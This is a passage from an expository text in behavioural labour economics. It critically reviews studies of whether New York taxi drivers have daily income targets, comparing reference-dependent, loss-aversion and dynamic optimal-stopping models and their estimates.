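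With all the controls in place, every version gives a positive effect, although the largest is almost four times the smallest. The choice of version matters even more when day and night shifts are separated. The equation with categories gives 0.81 for day shifts and 0.04 for night shifts, while the separate regressions give 0.27 for both. Farber's own 2015 estimates, which used categories without location controls, imply 0.91 by day and 0.07 by night. The contrast between day and night probably comes mostly from the form of the equation rather than from a difference between two kinds of driver.

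In the lecture slides *Why Can't You Find a Taxi in the Rain?*, Farber (2015) plotted about 100 million trips by paired categories of hours and income, and saw a large effect of hours and not much effect of income. Thakral and Tô's figures also show a larger effect of hours. At 8.5 hours, $26 more income raises the chance of stopping from 13.2 percent to about 13.6 percent, while ten more minutes of work raise it by more than twice as much. Even a small income effect is evidence against the strict neoclassical prediction of zero, provided that it really is an effect of income.

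### Fatigue, future earnings and the order of the takings

If two drivers have both been out for 8.5 hours, the one who has earned more may have carried more passengers and rested less. He would then be more tired and go home sooner, even without an income target. Thakral and Tô therefore controlled for minutes spent working and for time with passengers in each hour. Most of the remaining variation in income came from distance, tips, airport fares and the number of trips, and also controlling for these left the estimate unchanged.

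They also used the speed of other drivers in the same neighbourhood as an instrument, since light traffic raises earnings without the driver trying harder. Earnings in the most recent hour still made drivers more likely to stop, but the estimate was only about twice its standard error. None of this measures tiredness directly, and the simulations don't help because the simulated drivers respond only to the clock.

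A driver who needs cash tonight would also stop sooner after a good day, even without an income target. Thakral and Tô tested this explanation on 261 drivers who appeared to own their cabs, when a cab licence cost almost a million dollars. If a shortage of cash explained the income effect, the effect should have been smaller for these drivers, but it was larger than average, at 0.63. An owner with heavy loan payments could still be short of cash, but it is hard to see why owners as a group would be shorter of it than drivers who lease.

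The equation also assumes that the controls capture what the driver can expect to earn next. If they don't, his income so far may affect his decision because it helps him predict his earnings in the next hour. In the 2013 records, good hours tended to follow good hours across the city. That should encourage a driver with high takings to continue, so it would hide an income effect instead of creating a false one. An individual fare can instead encourage him to stop, if it takes him somewhere with few passengers. A model that covers more than the next trip has to account for both effects.

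The records also don't show when a driver gave up. They end with his last drop-off, so an hour of searching without finding another passenger looks the same as going straight home. Thakral and Tô found that drivers spent an average of 11.2 minutes searching for their last passenger in the lowest-earning tenth of shifts and 10.1 minutes in the highest-earning tenth. If searches after the last drop-off follow the same pattern, drivers do more unrecorded searching on low-earning shifts, and the estimates slightly understate how much sooner they stop on high-earning ones.

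Finally, a single coefficient for income gives $50 from the morning rush the same effect on stopping as $50 from the last few trips. That would be right for a driver with a fixed daily target, who cares only about the total. When Thakral and Tô let the effect vary with the hour in which the money was earned, recent earnings mattered much more than earnings from early in the shift.

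## Specifying the driver's reference point

Economists who use loss aversion to explain why recent earnings matter more than earlier ones have to specify the figure the driver compares his takings with. No trip record contains that figure, and their estimates of λ depend heavily on what they substitute for it.

### How loss-averse the driver would have to be

Suppose the invented driver stops at $240 on both days because he prefers to, not out of habit. Let u₋ be the weight he gives a dollar below the target and u₊ the weight he gives a dollar above it, so that λ = u₋/u₊. Let v′(H) be his marginal disutility of effort, meaning how much he dislikes working another hour after H hours, measured in the same units.

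On the $40 day he goes home after six hours. Another hour would bring in $40, all of it above the target, so 40u₊ can't be more than v′(6). On the $20 day he keeps driving for twelve hours. The end of that shift brought in $20 an hour, all of it below the target, so 20u₋ can't be less than v′(12). If marginal effort cost never falls as the shift goes on, then

40u₊ ≤ v′(6) ≤ v′(12) ≤ 20u₋

and λ is at least 2. That number is the ratio of the two rates of pay. If he also stopped at $240 on a day that paid $60 an hour, λ would have to be at least 3.

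A λ of 2 is enough only if another hour is no harder after twelve hours than after six. If effort grows with the square of hours, as in the first section's table, another hour is twice as hard after twelve, and λ must be at least 4. If effort grows more steeply, as an underlying elasticity of 0.5 implies, it is four times as hard, and λ must be at least 8. Farber notes in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* that existing estimates, mostly from laboratory experiments, lie between 1.5 and 2.5. With a λ of 2.5 and the same elasticity, a driver would stop at his target on two different days only if their hourly pay differed by no more than 36 percent. If a real driver stopped at $240 even when hourly pay doubled, that would be easier to explain by habit than by loss aversion of the usual strength.

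The derivation assumes that an hour is equally tiring on both days. If the driver valued avoiding another hour of work at $40 after six busy hours and $20 after twelve quiet ones, he would stop at $240 on both days even without loss aversion.

It also assumes that the target is the same on both days. A driver who follows the best plan in the first section's table works 6 hours for $120 on the slow day and 12 hours for $480 on the good day. An economist could call him neoclassical, or could say that his target was $120 on the slow day and $480 on the good day, in which case any λ above 1 would fit his behaviour.

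### A hidden target

Farber (2008), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, tried to infer the target from the stopping decisions themselves, using the trip sheets from his 2005 study. In his model, the target of driver i on day d is

T(i, d) = m(i) + e(i, d)

where m(i) is the driver's average target and e(i, d) is a random daily amount that the economist never observes. The random part has the same variance for every driver.

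Crawford and Meng report that, with enough parameters, Farber's targeting model fitted better than a neoclassical one, and the probability of stopping rose substantially when a driver reached his estimated target. But the targets varied so much between shifts that, in Farber's view, their power to predict a day's work "would be quite limited". Suppose the invented driver's target averages $240 with a standard deviation of $60. On days when he earns $20 an hour, he would reach it after 9 to 15 hours about two-thirds of the time, so knowing his average target would be little help in predicting when he will go home.

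Farber also estimated that most shifts ended before the driver reached his target. On those shifts, every dollar has the same weight, u₋, and the driver behaves much like a neoclassical driver who values money highly. The kink would matter only on the minority of shifts that reached it. Farber concluded that reference-dependent preferences did not have an important role.

Some of the instability may have come from Farber's model. Crawford and Meng (2008), in *New York City Cabdrivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, an early draft of their 2011 paper, report that drivers in this sample took in $198 on an average Friday and $164 on an average Tuesday. If drivers expect more on Fridays, they may also aim for more. Farber let drivers' general tendency to stop vary by day of the week but gave each driver the same average target all week, so his model treated any regular difference between Tuesday and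 Friday targets as random.

### Expected income

A theory of where targets come from would leave less room for adjusting them afterwards. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that people compare outcomes with what they recently expected. Someone who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even if she earned less than that before. In their model, utility is

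u(c | r) = m(c) + n(c | r)

Here c is what the person gets and r is the reference point. The first term is ordinary utility. The second adds gains and losses relative to r, separately for each thing the person cares about, such as money and leisure. If she was unsure what to expect, she compares what she gets with each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. For example, $50 is partly a gain and partly a loss to someone who expected either nothing or $100.

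Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people predict their own behaviour correctly. A driver can't expect to work 12 hours if, on the day, he would want to go home after 8. A personal equilibrium is a plan that the driver would carry out if he expected to, and if there are several, they assume he follows the one he likes best. When he knows everything in advance, this is the plan with the highest ordinary utility, because an outcome that matches expectations contains no gains or losses. The theory therefore predicts that the invented driver would behave like a neoclassical driver if he knew the day before what each day would pay. With the effort costs in the first section's table, he would plan to work 6 hours on the slow day and 12 on the good one, instead of stopping at $240 on both.

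Surprises are different. Suppose λ is 2 and the driver expects to earn $120 before lunch and $120 after. At lunchtime he learns that he will earn only $80 in the afternoon, for work he would pay $100 to avoid.

- If the morning brought in $120 as expected, the afternoon's $80 would reduce a shortfall. It counts as $160, so he carries on.
- If the morning unexpectedly brought in $240, he has already earned what he expected for the day. The $80 counts as $80, so he goes home.
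- If he had known since yesterday that the morning would bring in $240, he would have expected $360 for the day. The $80 again counts as $160, and he carries on.

In the last two cases he has earned the same amount by lunchtime and faces the same afternoon. Kőszegi and Rabin can therefore allow for drivers who go home early after a lucky morning without predicting that higher pay generally makes people work less.

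In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, the reference point consists of beliefs from the recent past, so somebody who has long expected $100 and learns five minutes beforehand that she won't get it still feels the loss. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that deciding which expectations count as recent takes judgement. For a taxi driver, the relevant expectations might be those he had last night or one trip ago.

If only surprises matter, the importance of reference dependence depends on how much of a driver's pay is surprising. *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* estimates this from average earnings in New York cabs for each of the 43,824 hours from 2009 to 2013. Differences between years and a fare increase accounted for 11.1 percent of the variation in log hourly earnings, and the hour of the day, day of the week, week of the year and holidays accounted for another 76.8 percent. Farber treated the remaining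 12.1 percent as unanticipated, and concluded that reference dependence could explain only a small part of how working hours vary.

One-eighth is probably too low for an individual driver, whose pay varies more than the citywide average. The total also includes the difference between rush hour and the middle of the night, which is irrelevant to a day driver deciding whether to stay out past three o'clock. Drivers may also predict a given week's normal pay less accurately than a regression on five years of data, though they may know about a concert that the regression leaves out. Even the citywide figure of one-eighth amounts to a typical surprise of about 8 percent in an hour's pay. The estimate also doesn't limit the influence of a fixed $240 target, which a driver reaches early on any busy day, whether or not he expected it to be busy.

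### Targets for income and hours

To estimate the theory on Farber's trip sheets, Crawford and Meng set a driver's income and hours targets for each shift to his averages on earlier shifts in the sample that fell on the same weekday. The targets therefore don't depend on what happens during the shift they are used to explain. A driver's first shift on each weekday has no earlier shift to average, so Crawford and Meng had to drop 3,124 of the 13,461 trips.

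Their utility function gives weight 1 − η to ordinary utility and weight η to gains and losses. Earning less than the income target is a loss, and so is working longer than the hours target. If losses count ℓ times as much as gains, a dollar above the income target has a weight of 1 and a dollar below it has a weight of

λ = 1 − η + ηℓ

We can infer only this combination from stopping decisions. For example, λ is 2 both for a driver who cares only about gains and losses and has ℓ = 2, and for a driver who weights ordinary utility and gain-loss utility equally and has ℓ = 3.

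A driver with targets for both income and hours becomes less willing to continue as he reaches each one. Suppose the invented driver usually earns $240 in 8 hours. On the $40 day he reaches his income target after 6 hours and his hours target after 8. On the $20 day he reaches his hours target first, with $160, and his income target after 12 hours. Before he reaches either target, he is more willing to work than a neoclassical driver, because he wants to avoid a loss of income and has not yet worked longer than expected. Between the two targets, the extra weights on income and effort cancel, so he weighs them as a neoclassical driver would. After he reaches both, he is less willing to work than a neoclassical driver.

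If he stops at whichever target he reaches second, he works 8 hours on the good day and 12 on the slow one. Crawford and Meng's main estimates imply similar behaviour. A driver with targets of $160 and 7.8 hours would work 9.6 hours at $16.70 an hour, but 7.8 hours at any of the rates they calculated between $21.30 and $25.30. His hours fall as pay rises on bad days and don't change with pay on good ones, so the elasticity across a mixture of such days is negative.

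To test the idea without relying on the full model, they split the shifts by whether the first hour's takings were above or below the driver's average and estimated the stopping equation separately for each group. The table gives the change in the probability of stopping, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| First hour's takings | One more hour worked | $100 more income |
|---|---|---|
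| Above expectation | 2.8 (1.0) | 3.5 (3.1) |
| Below expectation | 0.5 (0.4) | 3.7 (2.5) |

Hours had a statistically significant effect only after a good start, and income only after a bad one. Crawford and Meng interpret this as drivers stopping at the second target they reach, which after a good start is likely to be the hours target. In a neoclassical model, early luck shouldn't change which of the two matters. But the estimated effect of income is almost the same size in both rows and differs mainly in precision. The evidence for a reversal comes from the effect of hours, which differs between the rows by 2.3 points, about twice the standard error of that difference.

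The 2008 draft by Crawford and Meng had found the opposite pattern, in which income mattered on good days and hours on bad ones. They took that too as support for two targets, with drivers stopping at the first one they reached. In 2011 they attributed the earlier result to how they had split the sample, by earnings over the whole shift, which depend partly on when the driver stops. The correction is sensible, but if drivers may stop at either the first or the second target, both patterns can count in the theory's favour, and only the absence of any switch between income and hours counts against it.

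Crawford and Meng also looked for jumps in the probability of stopping when drivers passed their targets. With all their controls, passing the usual hours for that weekday raised the probability by 15.5 percentage points, and passing the usual income raised it by 5.6. When the targets were the same for every weekday, the jumps were only 3.0 and 2.0 points. But a driver may have ordinary reasons to finish at his usual time. If he picks up his daughter from school every Tuesday, his average Tuesday hours will predict when he stops, even if he has no aversion to working longer. Thakral and Tô also object that commitments can coincide with expected hours.

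The estimate of λ for income depends on how the targets are defined, even with the same 10,337 trips.

| Targets in Crawford and Meng's model | λ for income |
|---|---|
| Income and hours, from earlier shifts on that weekday | 1.51 |
| The same, using later shifts as well | 1.30 |
| As in the first row, with drivers predicting each trip from time and place | 1.26 |
| Income and hours, the same on every weekday | 1.11 |
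| Income only, from earlier shifts on that weekday | 3.01 |

The third version fits best. Only the last allows a λ large enough for the invented driver to stop at $240 on both days. Adding an hours target makes his behaviour harder to explain, because twelve hours on the slow day may then count as a loss too. It is also somewhat uncertain whether these values differ from 1. A test based on the standard errors shows no significant difference in most versions, but the likelihood ratio test, which Crawford and Meng consider more reliable here, usually shows one.

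### A reference point that moves during the shift

A target based on previous Tuesdays is fixed for the whole day, so it can't explain why recent earnings matter more. Thakral and Tô measured the difference with their separate regression at 8.5 hours, in which 10 percent more income, about $26, raised the probability of stopping by 3 percent overall. The next table shows how much the same $26 raised that probability when the driver earned it in a particular hour.

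| Hour in which he earned the extra $26 | Change in the probability of stopping |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 3 | −0.4% |
| 4 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.6% |
| 6 | 4.9% |
| 7 | 7.9% |
| 8 | 10.2% |

These are percentages of a baseline of 13.2 percent, so an extra $26 in the eighth hour raises the probability to about 14.6 percent. The average driver took about $31 an hour, so an extra $26 in one hour is an unusually large windfall. The standard errors are around 0.6, so the figures for the first four hours are indistinguishable from zero. Earnings from the day before had no significant effect either.

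The location of the last drop-off explains some of the effect of recent earnings. When Thakral and Tô controlled for neighbourhood, the figure for the eighth hour fell from 16.5 to 10.2 percent, and more precise controls might reduce it further. But the figures for the sixth and seventh hours barely changed, so a convenient last drop-off doesn't explain the gradual decline. The same pattern appeared at other points in the shift, from 5.5 to 11 hours.

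To explain it, Thakral and Tô let the target catch up with the day's surprises. The driver starts with a target T₀, which they set to his average income on that weekday, leaving out the shift in question. After each trip, they calculate the surprise by comparing the fare with what a trip of that length should have brought in, given the time, place and weather. Adding the surprises so far to T₀ gives E, the income he should now expect for the day. His new target is a mixture of the old one and this updated expectation:

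new target = θ × old target + (1 − θ) × E

If θ is 1, the target never moves during the shift. If θ is 0, the target moves at once by the full amount of every surprise, so a lucky fare never brings the driver closer to it, and he behaves like a neoclassical driver. Recent luck matters more than old luck only when θ is between 0 and 1.

They estimated θ at 0.84 per trip, so the target absorbs about 40 percent of a surprise within an hour and about 90 percent within four hours. Suppose the invented driver starts with a target of $240 and gets $50 more than expected from an airport fare. An hour later his target is about $260, and he is still $30 closer to it than he would have been without the extra $50. After four hours his target is about $285, and he is only $5 closer. The same fare therefore raises his chance of going home more if he gets it late in the shift.

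Thakral and Tô compared this model with others on repeated samples of 150,000 trips. In the table, a log likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

| Reference point for income | λ | Average log likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (assumed) | −27,295 |
| The driver's average over all his shifts | 1.48 | −27,242 |
| What he expected after the previous trip | 2.15 | −27,207 |
| His weekday average, fixed during the shift | 2.03 | −27,061 |
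| His weekday average, adjusting during the shift | 2.62 | −26,859 |
| Adjusting, with a range of possible incomes | 5.20 | −26,709 |
| Adjusting, with a target for hours as well | 1.81 | −26,674 |

Allowing the weekday target to adjust clearly improves the fit and raises λ from 2.0 to 2.6, because a model with a fixed target averages the strong response to money earned recently with the weak response to money earned earlier. But λ ranges from about 1.5 to 5.2 across the table, while the standard error of the 2.6 estimate is only 0.3. Finding out what a driver compares his income with would therefore tell us more about how much he minds falling short than adding trips would.

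The third row shows a test of one reading of Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, in which the reference point is what the driver expected one trip or one hour ago. Money earned since then would have its full effect, and earlier money would have none. In fact the effect fades gradually over about four hours, and the model with a single lag fits less well. Thakral and Tô's version can be seen as repairing the theory by having drivers compare their income with a weighted average of many past expectations.

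They chose this form after seeing that recent earnings mattered more, so its fit to that pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. Still, they fitted the model to individual stopping decisions, not to the hour-by-hour effects, and it came close to reproducing those effects. Ordinary diminishing returns to money are not a plausible alternative, since by their calculation drivers would need a coefficient of risk aversion above 100. A more serious alternative is that recent earnings affect what a forward-looking driver expects to gain by continuing, and Buchholz and colleagues argue that such rational planning explains patterns others have taken for biases.

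### What could count against each version

Blow and Crawford prove that the driver with targets of $120 and $480 is an instance of a general problem. Unless the economist can predict reference points from the available data, some reference-dependent utility function will fit virtually any set of choices. Even when the reference points are known, the model must also have constant sensitivity, which means that a driver's trade-off between money and effort may depend on which side of each target he is on but not on where the targets are. Without that restriction, an economist could give him different tastes for every target and still fit nearly any set of choices.

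The proposed reference points differ in how much they rule out.

| Reference point | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed sum, such as $240 | Early and late money having different effects | Late money has a much larger effect |
| A hidden target that varies at random | Almost nothing on a single day | Farber's estimated targets varied too much to predict much |
| Recent expectations of income | Shorter shifts when drivers know in advance that pay will be high | Farber found that hours rise with expected pay |
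| Past averages of income and hours | Early luck not changing whether income or hours matters | The effect of hours changes, but the effect of income barely does |
| A target that adjusts during the shift | Old surprises mattering as much as new ones, or a sudden cut-off | The effect fades gradually in the data that inspired the model |

Expected income also has trouble explaining why drivers in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* worked more after unexpected increases in pay, as well as expected ones. A defender can reply that the target adjusts within hours, so most of the surprise has worn off by the end of a good day. This is consistent with Thakral and Tô's results. But an economist could also use this reply to move the reference point whenever a prediction fails, so anyone who makes it should keep to the speed of adjustment that Thakral and Tô estimated instead of choosing a new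 one for each data set.

Blow and Crawford reanalysed Farber's trip sheets using the kind of target Crawford and Meng had used, with as few other assumptions as they could. They analysed each driver separately, without assuming a formula for utility. For most drivers, no neoclassical preferences could explain every choice. Reference-dependent preferences could explain almost all the choices of most drivers. Because a flexible model can easily fit even random choices, they penalised each model for its flexibility. With this penalty, neither model was clearly better overall, though the reference-dependent model did better for a significant fraction of drivers. They also found that targets for hours mattered more than targets for income.

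## Accounting for what the driver expects to earn next

Economists treat the end of a shift as an optimal stopping problem. After each trip, the driver keeps working only if the continuation value is positive, assuming he will stop at the best time later. If the continuation value tends to be low when earnings are high, he will be more likely to stop after earning a lot, just as he would if he had an income target.

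### A good fare to a quiet neighbourhood

Suppose a driver has no income target and values an hour off work at $30. In Manhattan he takes $13 every 20 minutes, so each trip leaves him $3 better off than not working. He then gets a $45 fare to the far side of Queens. Finding a passenger there and getting back to Manhattan takes 40 minutes and brings in $14, which leaves him $6 worse off than if he had stopped. Whether he carries on depends on how soon he has to return the cab.

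| Time left | Gain from carrying on in Manhattan | Gain from carrying on in Queens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $9 | −$3 |
| 3 hours | $27 | $15 |

If the driver is in Queens with an hour left in his shift, he goes home, although he would have kept working if he were in Manhattan. With three hours left, he drives back to Manhattan because he can still make seven trips there worth $21 to him. An economist who looked only at income would find that a large fare makes him stop if it comes late in the shift but not if it comes early.

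Thakral and Tô explained a pattern like this with a target that adjusts during the shift. The drivers in their model look one trip ahead, and controls for time, weather and location stand in for everything after that. A driver who really looked only one trip ahead would go home from Queens in both rows of the table.

Buchholz and colleagues used the 2012 records to measure how much such trips change a driver's earnings. They calculated hourly earnings from one drop-off to the next, which includes the time spent looking for a passenger. The table shows differences from earnings in Manhattan, where drivers made about $40 an hour.

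| Destination | Hourly earnings on the trip there | Hourly earnings on the next trip |
|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn | +$4.61 | −$6.65 |
| Queens | +$10.92 | −$10.40 |
| The Bronx | +$14.14 | −$16.48 |
| Newark Airport | +$53.28 | −$25.26 |

### Solving for the best time to stop

In the model that Buchholz and colleagues built to capture this, the driver's state after each trip consists of his income so far (r), his hours so far (h) and the borough he is in (ℓ). If he stops, his payoff is

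u(r, h) = r + θ₁h + θ₂h²

plus a random amount. The two θs describe how the cost of his time changes over the shift. If he carries on, he has to continue until he has dropped off another passenger. He then faces the same choice with more income, more hours and perhaps a different borough.

Buchholz and colleagues used trip records from July to early September 2012 to estimate the driver's prospects. They divided income into 20 bands of about $36, hours into 20 bands of about 47 minutes, and location into Manhattan, Brooklyn and Queens, which gives 1,200 possible states. They counted how often drivers in each state moved to each of the others on their next trip, with separate counts for day and night shifts, weekdays and weekends, and five levels of average earnings that day. The counts reflect traffic, rest breaks and competition from other cabs, so the researchers didn't have to model these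 separately.

The next step is backward induction, which means solving the last decision first. Every driver in the model stops by 15 hours, so the value of reaching that point is just u. For each earlier state, the calculation is

C(r, h, ℓ) = the average of W(r′, h′, ℓ′) over the possible next trips

W(r, h, ℓ) = σ log[exp(u(r, h)/σ) + exp(C(r, h, ℓ)/σ)]

C is the expected payoff from carrying on, so C − u is the continuation value. W is the value of being free to choose. Its formula follows from assuming that stopping and carrying on each come with an independent random amount from an extreme-value distribution, whose size depends on σ. The same assumption gives

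Pr(stop) = exp(u/σ) / [exp(u/σ) + exp(C/σ)]

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/σ, in the economists' version, where the driver makes no errors.

Finally, Buchholz and colleagues choose the values of θ₁, θ₂ and σ that make the recorded decisions most likely. For a shift of 22 trips, they calculate the probability of the driver's decisions by multiplying the probabilities of continuing after each of the first 21 trips by the probability of stopping after the last. They estimate the model separately for eight groups of shifts, split by day or night, weekday or weekend, and driver-owned or fleet cab.

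At the point where owner-drivers on weekday day shifts typically stop, another hour's work costs them $40.73 and they are earning $36.94 an hour. (The printed coefficients for this group, 208.70 and −7.93, don't give that cost when put into the printed formula, so the dollar figures are a better guide.) The estimate of σ is 14.65, which makes β about 0.07 per dollar. The difference between the two random amounts then has a standard deviation of about $27, more than twice the average fare, so much of what decides a driver's last trip is still unexplained.

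Buchholz and colleagues also had to adjust the estimation to get rising effort costs in every group. For a few of the eight groups, the most likely parameters combined a constant cost of time with very large random amounts, so the probability of stopping barely changed during the shift. Buchholz and colleagues therefore penalised large values of σ, using the smallest penalty that removed constant costs from every group. Drivers in this model work longer for higher pay because their effort costs rise, so the model's positive wage elasticity depends partly on the penalty.

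### Simulated drivers without targets

Buchholz and colleagues tested whether economists could mistake such drivers for target earners. They simulated shifts by combining real sequences of trips with the estimated stopping rule, then ran the usual regressions on the simulated shifts. In the model, raising one driver's pay by 10 percent lengthens the average shift from 7.39 to 7.87 hours, an elasticity of about 0.66. But regressing log hours on log hourly earnings, with other drivers' pay as the instrument, gave an elasticity of −0.60. This regression can therefore give a negative estimate even when drivers have no targets and work longer when pay rises.

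The same regression on the real records for those two months gave estimates between −0.16 and −0.19. The simulated estimates are more than three times as large, though Buchholz and colleagues describe them as slightly more negative. The simulation shows that the regression can be badly wrong, but it doesn't explain the size of the real estimates.

The model also only loosely reproduces Thakral and Tô's finding that the effect of earnings rises steadily the later they come. In the simulated data, with the timing regression adjusted as Buchholz and colleagues prefer, only seventh-hour earnings had a statistically significant effect, with an elasticity of 1.33 and a standard error of 0.67. The eighth-hour elasticity was 0.14. With eight independent tests at the 5 percent level, there is about a one-in-three chance of at least one false positive. In the model's favour, the effect estimated from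 real trips with the same regression also peaks in the seventh hour, but the simulated sample of 18,345 observations is too small to show whether the two patterns are alike.

### Where the late money came from

A dollar brings a driver equally close to an income target wherever he earns it. But if earnings late in a shift matter because of where trips end, money from a trip to a quiet area should have a different effect from money from a trip to a busy one. Buchholz and colleagues tested this by splitting the city's 260 taxi zones in half by how much drivers earned on their next trip after a drop-off there.

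Buchholz and colleagues also narrowed the window that Thakral and Tô had used, keeping only trips that ended within ten minutes of the eight-hour mark. The earlier regression controlled for total income, which included money earned after the eighth hour but before the decision to stop. The table shows the percentage change in the chance of stopping when earnings in a given hour are 1 percent higher, with standard errors in brackets.

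| Hour of earnings | All trips | Trips to areas with good prospects | Trips to areas with poor prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.460 (0.157) | 0.159 (0.218) | 0.287 (0.219) |
| 6 | 0.253 (0.156) | 0.092 (0.213) | 0.390 (0.222) |
| 7 | 1.135 (0.157) | 0.640 (0.217) | 0.122 (0.241) |
| 8 | 0.108 (0.167) | −1.619 (0.259) | 4.480 (0.403) |

In the eighth hour, money from trips to areas with poor prospects made drivers much more likely to stop, while money from trips to areas with good prospects made them less likely to stop. An income target alone can't explain the second effect. When Buchholz and colleagues instead compared Manhattan and Brooklyn with the outer boroughs, the estimate for areas with poor prospects remained large, at 3.447, but the estimate for areas with good prospects shrank to −0.244 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

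The seventh hour fits their explanation less well. In that hour, money from trips to areas with good prospects made drivers more likely to stop, with an elasticity of 0.640, about three times its standard error. The figure is 0.741 when they compare boroughs. A driver who went to Queens in the seventh hour may be back in Manhattan by the eighth, which would explain why money from trips to areas with poor prospects has little effect. But his prospects don't explain why money from trips to good areas would make him more likely to stop, while a target that has not yet adjusted to his earnings could explain it.

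It is also unclear what the 4.480 measures, because the regressions already control for the drop-off zone and so compare drivers with the same average prospects. Perhaps a driver who has just arrived from Manhattan differs from one making short trips around Queens, who has shown he is willing to keep working there. Prospects in a zone may also vary with the time of day in ways a single control misses.

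Drivers may also stop where it is convenient. The bases to which they return leased cabs are typically in Queens, yet the payoff from stopping in Buchholz and colleagues' model is the same in every borough. Stops made for convenience would therefore look like stops made because of poor earning prospects. In Thakral and Tô's regression with separate location effects for each driver, recent earnings still mattered more than earlier ones.

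### Whether good hours follow good hours

Thakral and Tô acknowledge that their estimates would overstate the effect of income if drivers with high recent earnings could expect to earn less next. They reject this possibility because good hours tended to follow good hours in their records, even after allowing for time and weather. But Buchholz and colleagues report that a driver who earns $20 an hour more than others at 2 pm on a Monday can expect to earn well below average in the following hour.

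These findings are compatible because Thakral and Tô's correlation, as their online appendix makes clear, is for the hourly market wage, an average over all the drivers working at the time. A busy evening raises that average for several hours. But some drivers are always setting off for Queens while others are coming back, so the average hides the fall in earnings that each of them experiences after a long trip, and that fall matters to a driver parked in Queens. The citywide correlation therefore doesn't answer the objection, and Thakral and Tô have to rely on their neighbourhood controls, which reduced the effect of late earnings without removing it.

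The fall doesn't last long. Buchholz and colleagues found that drivers who had earned $31.87 more than usual in their first four hours went on to earn $0.99 more in the next four. Early luck is therefore almost no guide to what a driver will earn later. They also assume in their model that drivers know from the start how busy the day is, and so learn nothing about it from their takings. A real driver might conclude from a good morning that it was worth staying out, which would hide some of the effect of a target.

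One of their tests largely avoids the dispute by comparing drivers with nearly identical prospects. They found 1.14 million cases in which two drivers had worked the same number of minutes that day and dropped off passengers within 200 metres and one minute of each other. If one had earned $100 more, his shift was on average 0.23 minutes shorter, with a standard error of 0.47 minutes. This is strong evidence against a fixed daily target.

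The matched pairs are weaker evidence against a target that adjusts, because they come from all points in the shift, and a difference in income after three hours should stop affecting the decision to quit long before either driver goes home. By a rough calculation from Thakral and Tô's stopping probabilities, an extra $26 after 8.5 hours should shorten the shift by about two minutes, far more than the matched pairs show. Restricting the comparison to late drop-offs and to money earned in the last hour would test the adjusting target directly.

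### What the utility function rules out

In Buchholz and colleagues' model, every dollar adds one unit to the driver's utility. Measuring utility in dollars is harmless, but giving every dollar the same weight is a substantive assumption because it sets λ to 1, which rules out income targets before the estimation begins. If the model reproduces a pattern, targets aren't needed to explain it, but drivers may still have them. To test for targets, an economist would have to estimate λ within the same model and check whether it differs from 1.

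The model could even include a target without identifying it as one. Its probabilities of moving between states depend on income so far, so if drivers slowed down after reaching a target, high income would appear in the model as a cause of poor prospects. Buchholz and colleagues call this "soft-quitting" and consider it unlikely, partly because of the result for matched drivers. They also concede that behavioural rules may be useful heuristics that happen to coincide with the best plan. For example, a driver who always goes home after a late airport fare may be following such a rule without ever having thought about his prospects.

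The assumed distribution of the random amounts matters too. *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Buchholz, Shum and Xu, 2018) cites a result by Magnac and Thesmar that economists must fully specify this distribution to recover the payoffs in such models without assuming a form for them. In a static model the distribution affects only the current choice, but here it also determines what the driver expects from his future choices, and so the value of carrying on.

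### A dynamic model with a target

Petterson (2024), in *Estimation of a Latent Reference Point*, also has drivers plan ahead, but allows them to have targets. His model gives a dollar a weight of 1 + α below the reference point and 1 − α above it, so that

λ = (1 + α)/(1 − α)

The reference point is the sum of two parts. The first is the average final income on shifts that passed through the same combination of income and hours. The second is a hidden amount that can change after each trip, with probabilities that the model estimates. Petterson fitted the model separately to each driver with more than 6,000 recorded trips in 2013. The estimates of α formed two clusters, one near zero, where drivers behave neoclassically, and another for drivers to whom the reference point matters a great deal. He notes that a 2018 working paper by Buchholz, Shum and Xu also found both kinds of response in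 taxi data.

For the randomly chosen driver whom Petterson examines in detail, α is 0.956, which makes λ about 44, far above the laboratory estimates. A driver with a λ of 44 would treat money above the reference point as almost worthless, so something other than loss aversion is probably contributing to the estimate.

A driver's location probably affects what he expects to earn next. Petterson left it out, along with the time of day and the weather, to keep the computation manageable, so the drivers in his model know only their income and hours. If a driver goes home after a late fare to Queens because there are few passengers there, the model can't represent that reason and may fit a reference point instead. Buchholz and colleagues include the borough, which is their main explanation, but leave out the income target, which is Petterson's.

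Petterson's results also differ from Thakral and Tô's more than he suggests. When he gave the simulated driver an extra $25 after eight hours, the driver's target rose by about $31 at once and then stayed about $20 higher. The same $25 given after the second trip of the shift barely moved the target. He takes this to confirm that recent earnings matter most. But in Thakral and Tô's model, money earned late in the shift matters because the target is slow to adjust to it. If the target rises as much as the driver's income, the driver is no closer to it than before.

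In *Can income targeting be explained by dynamic sample selection?*, Bessone and Pugliese (2021) propose an explanation that involves neither location nor a target. Suppose 100 drivers start the evening rested and 100 start it tired. The tired ones go home if the first hour pays badly, but everyone stays if it pays well. In the next hour, 10 percent of rested drivers and 50 percent of tired ones stop. The stopping rate is then 10 percent after a bad first hour and 30 percent after a good one, so drivers seem to stop because they have earned more, even though none of them cares how much they have already earned. Bessone and Pugliese prove that if pay takes only two values, this bias is at least as strong for recent pay as for earlier pay, so it could also make recent earnings seem more important.

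Controlling for the driver doesn't remove the bias, because the same person can be rested on Monday and tired on Tuesday. Buchholz and colleagues' basic model assumes that the random amounts are independent from one trip to the next, which rules out tiredness that lasts all evening. In one version they relax this assumption by allowing two hidden types of shift, and they estimate a slightly higher wage elasticity.

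### Data that could separate the explanations

An economist could start by fitting one model with boroughs, lasting tiredness and an unrestricted λ to the existing records. But income and prospects usually change together in those records, which makes their effects hard to separate. The table shows what each explanation predicts when something changes late in the shift.

| Change | Driver with no target | Driver close to a target |
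|---|---|---|
| $25 more income, with the same location, effort and prospects | No effect | More likely to stop |
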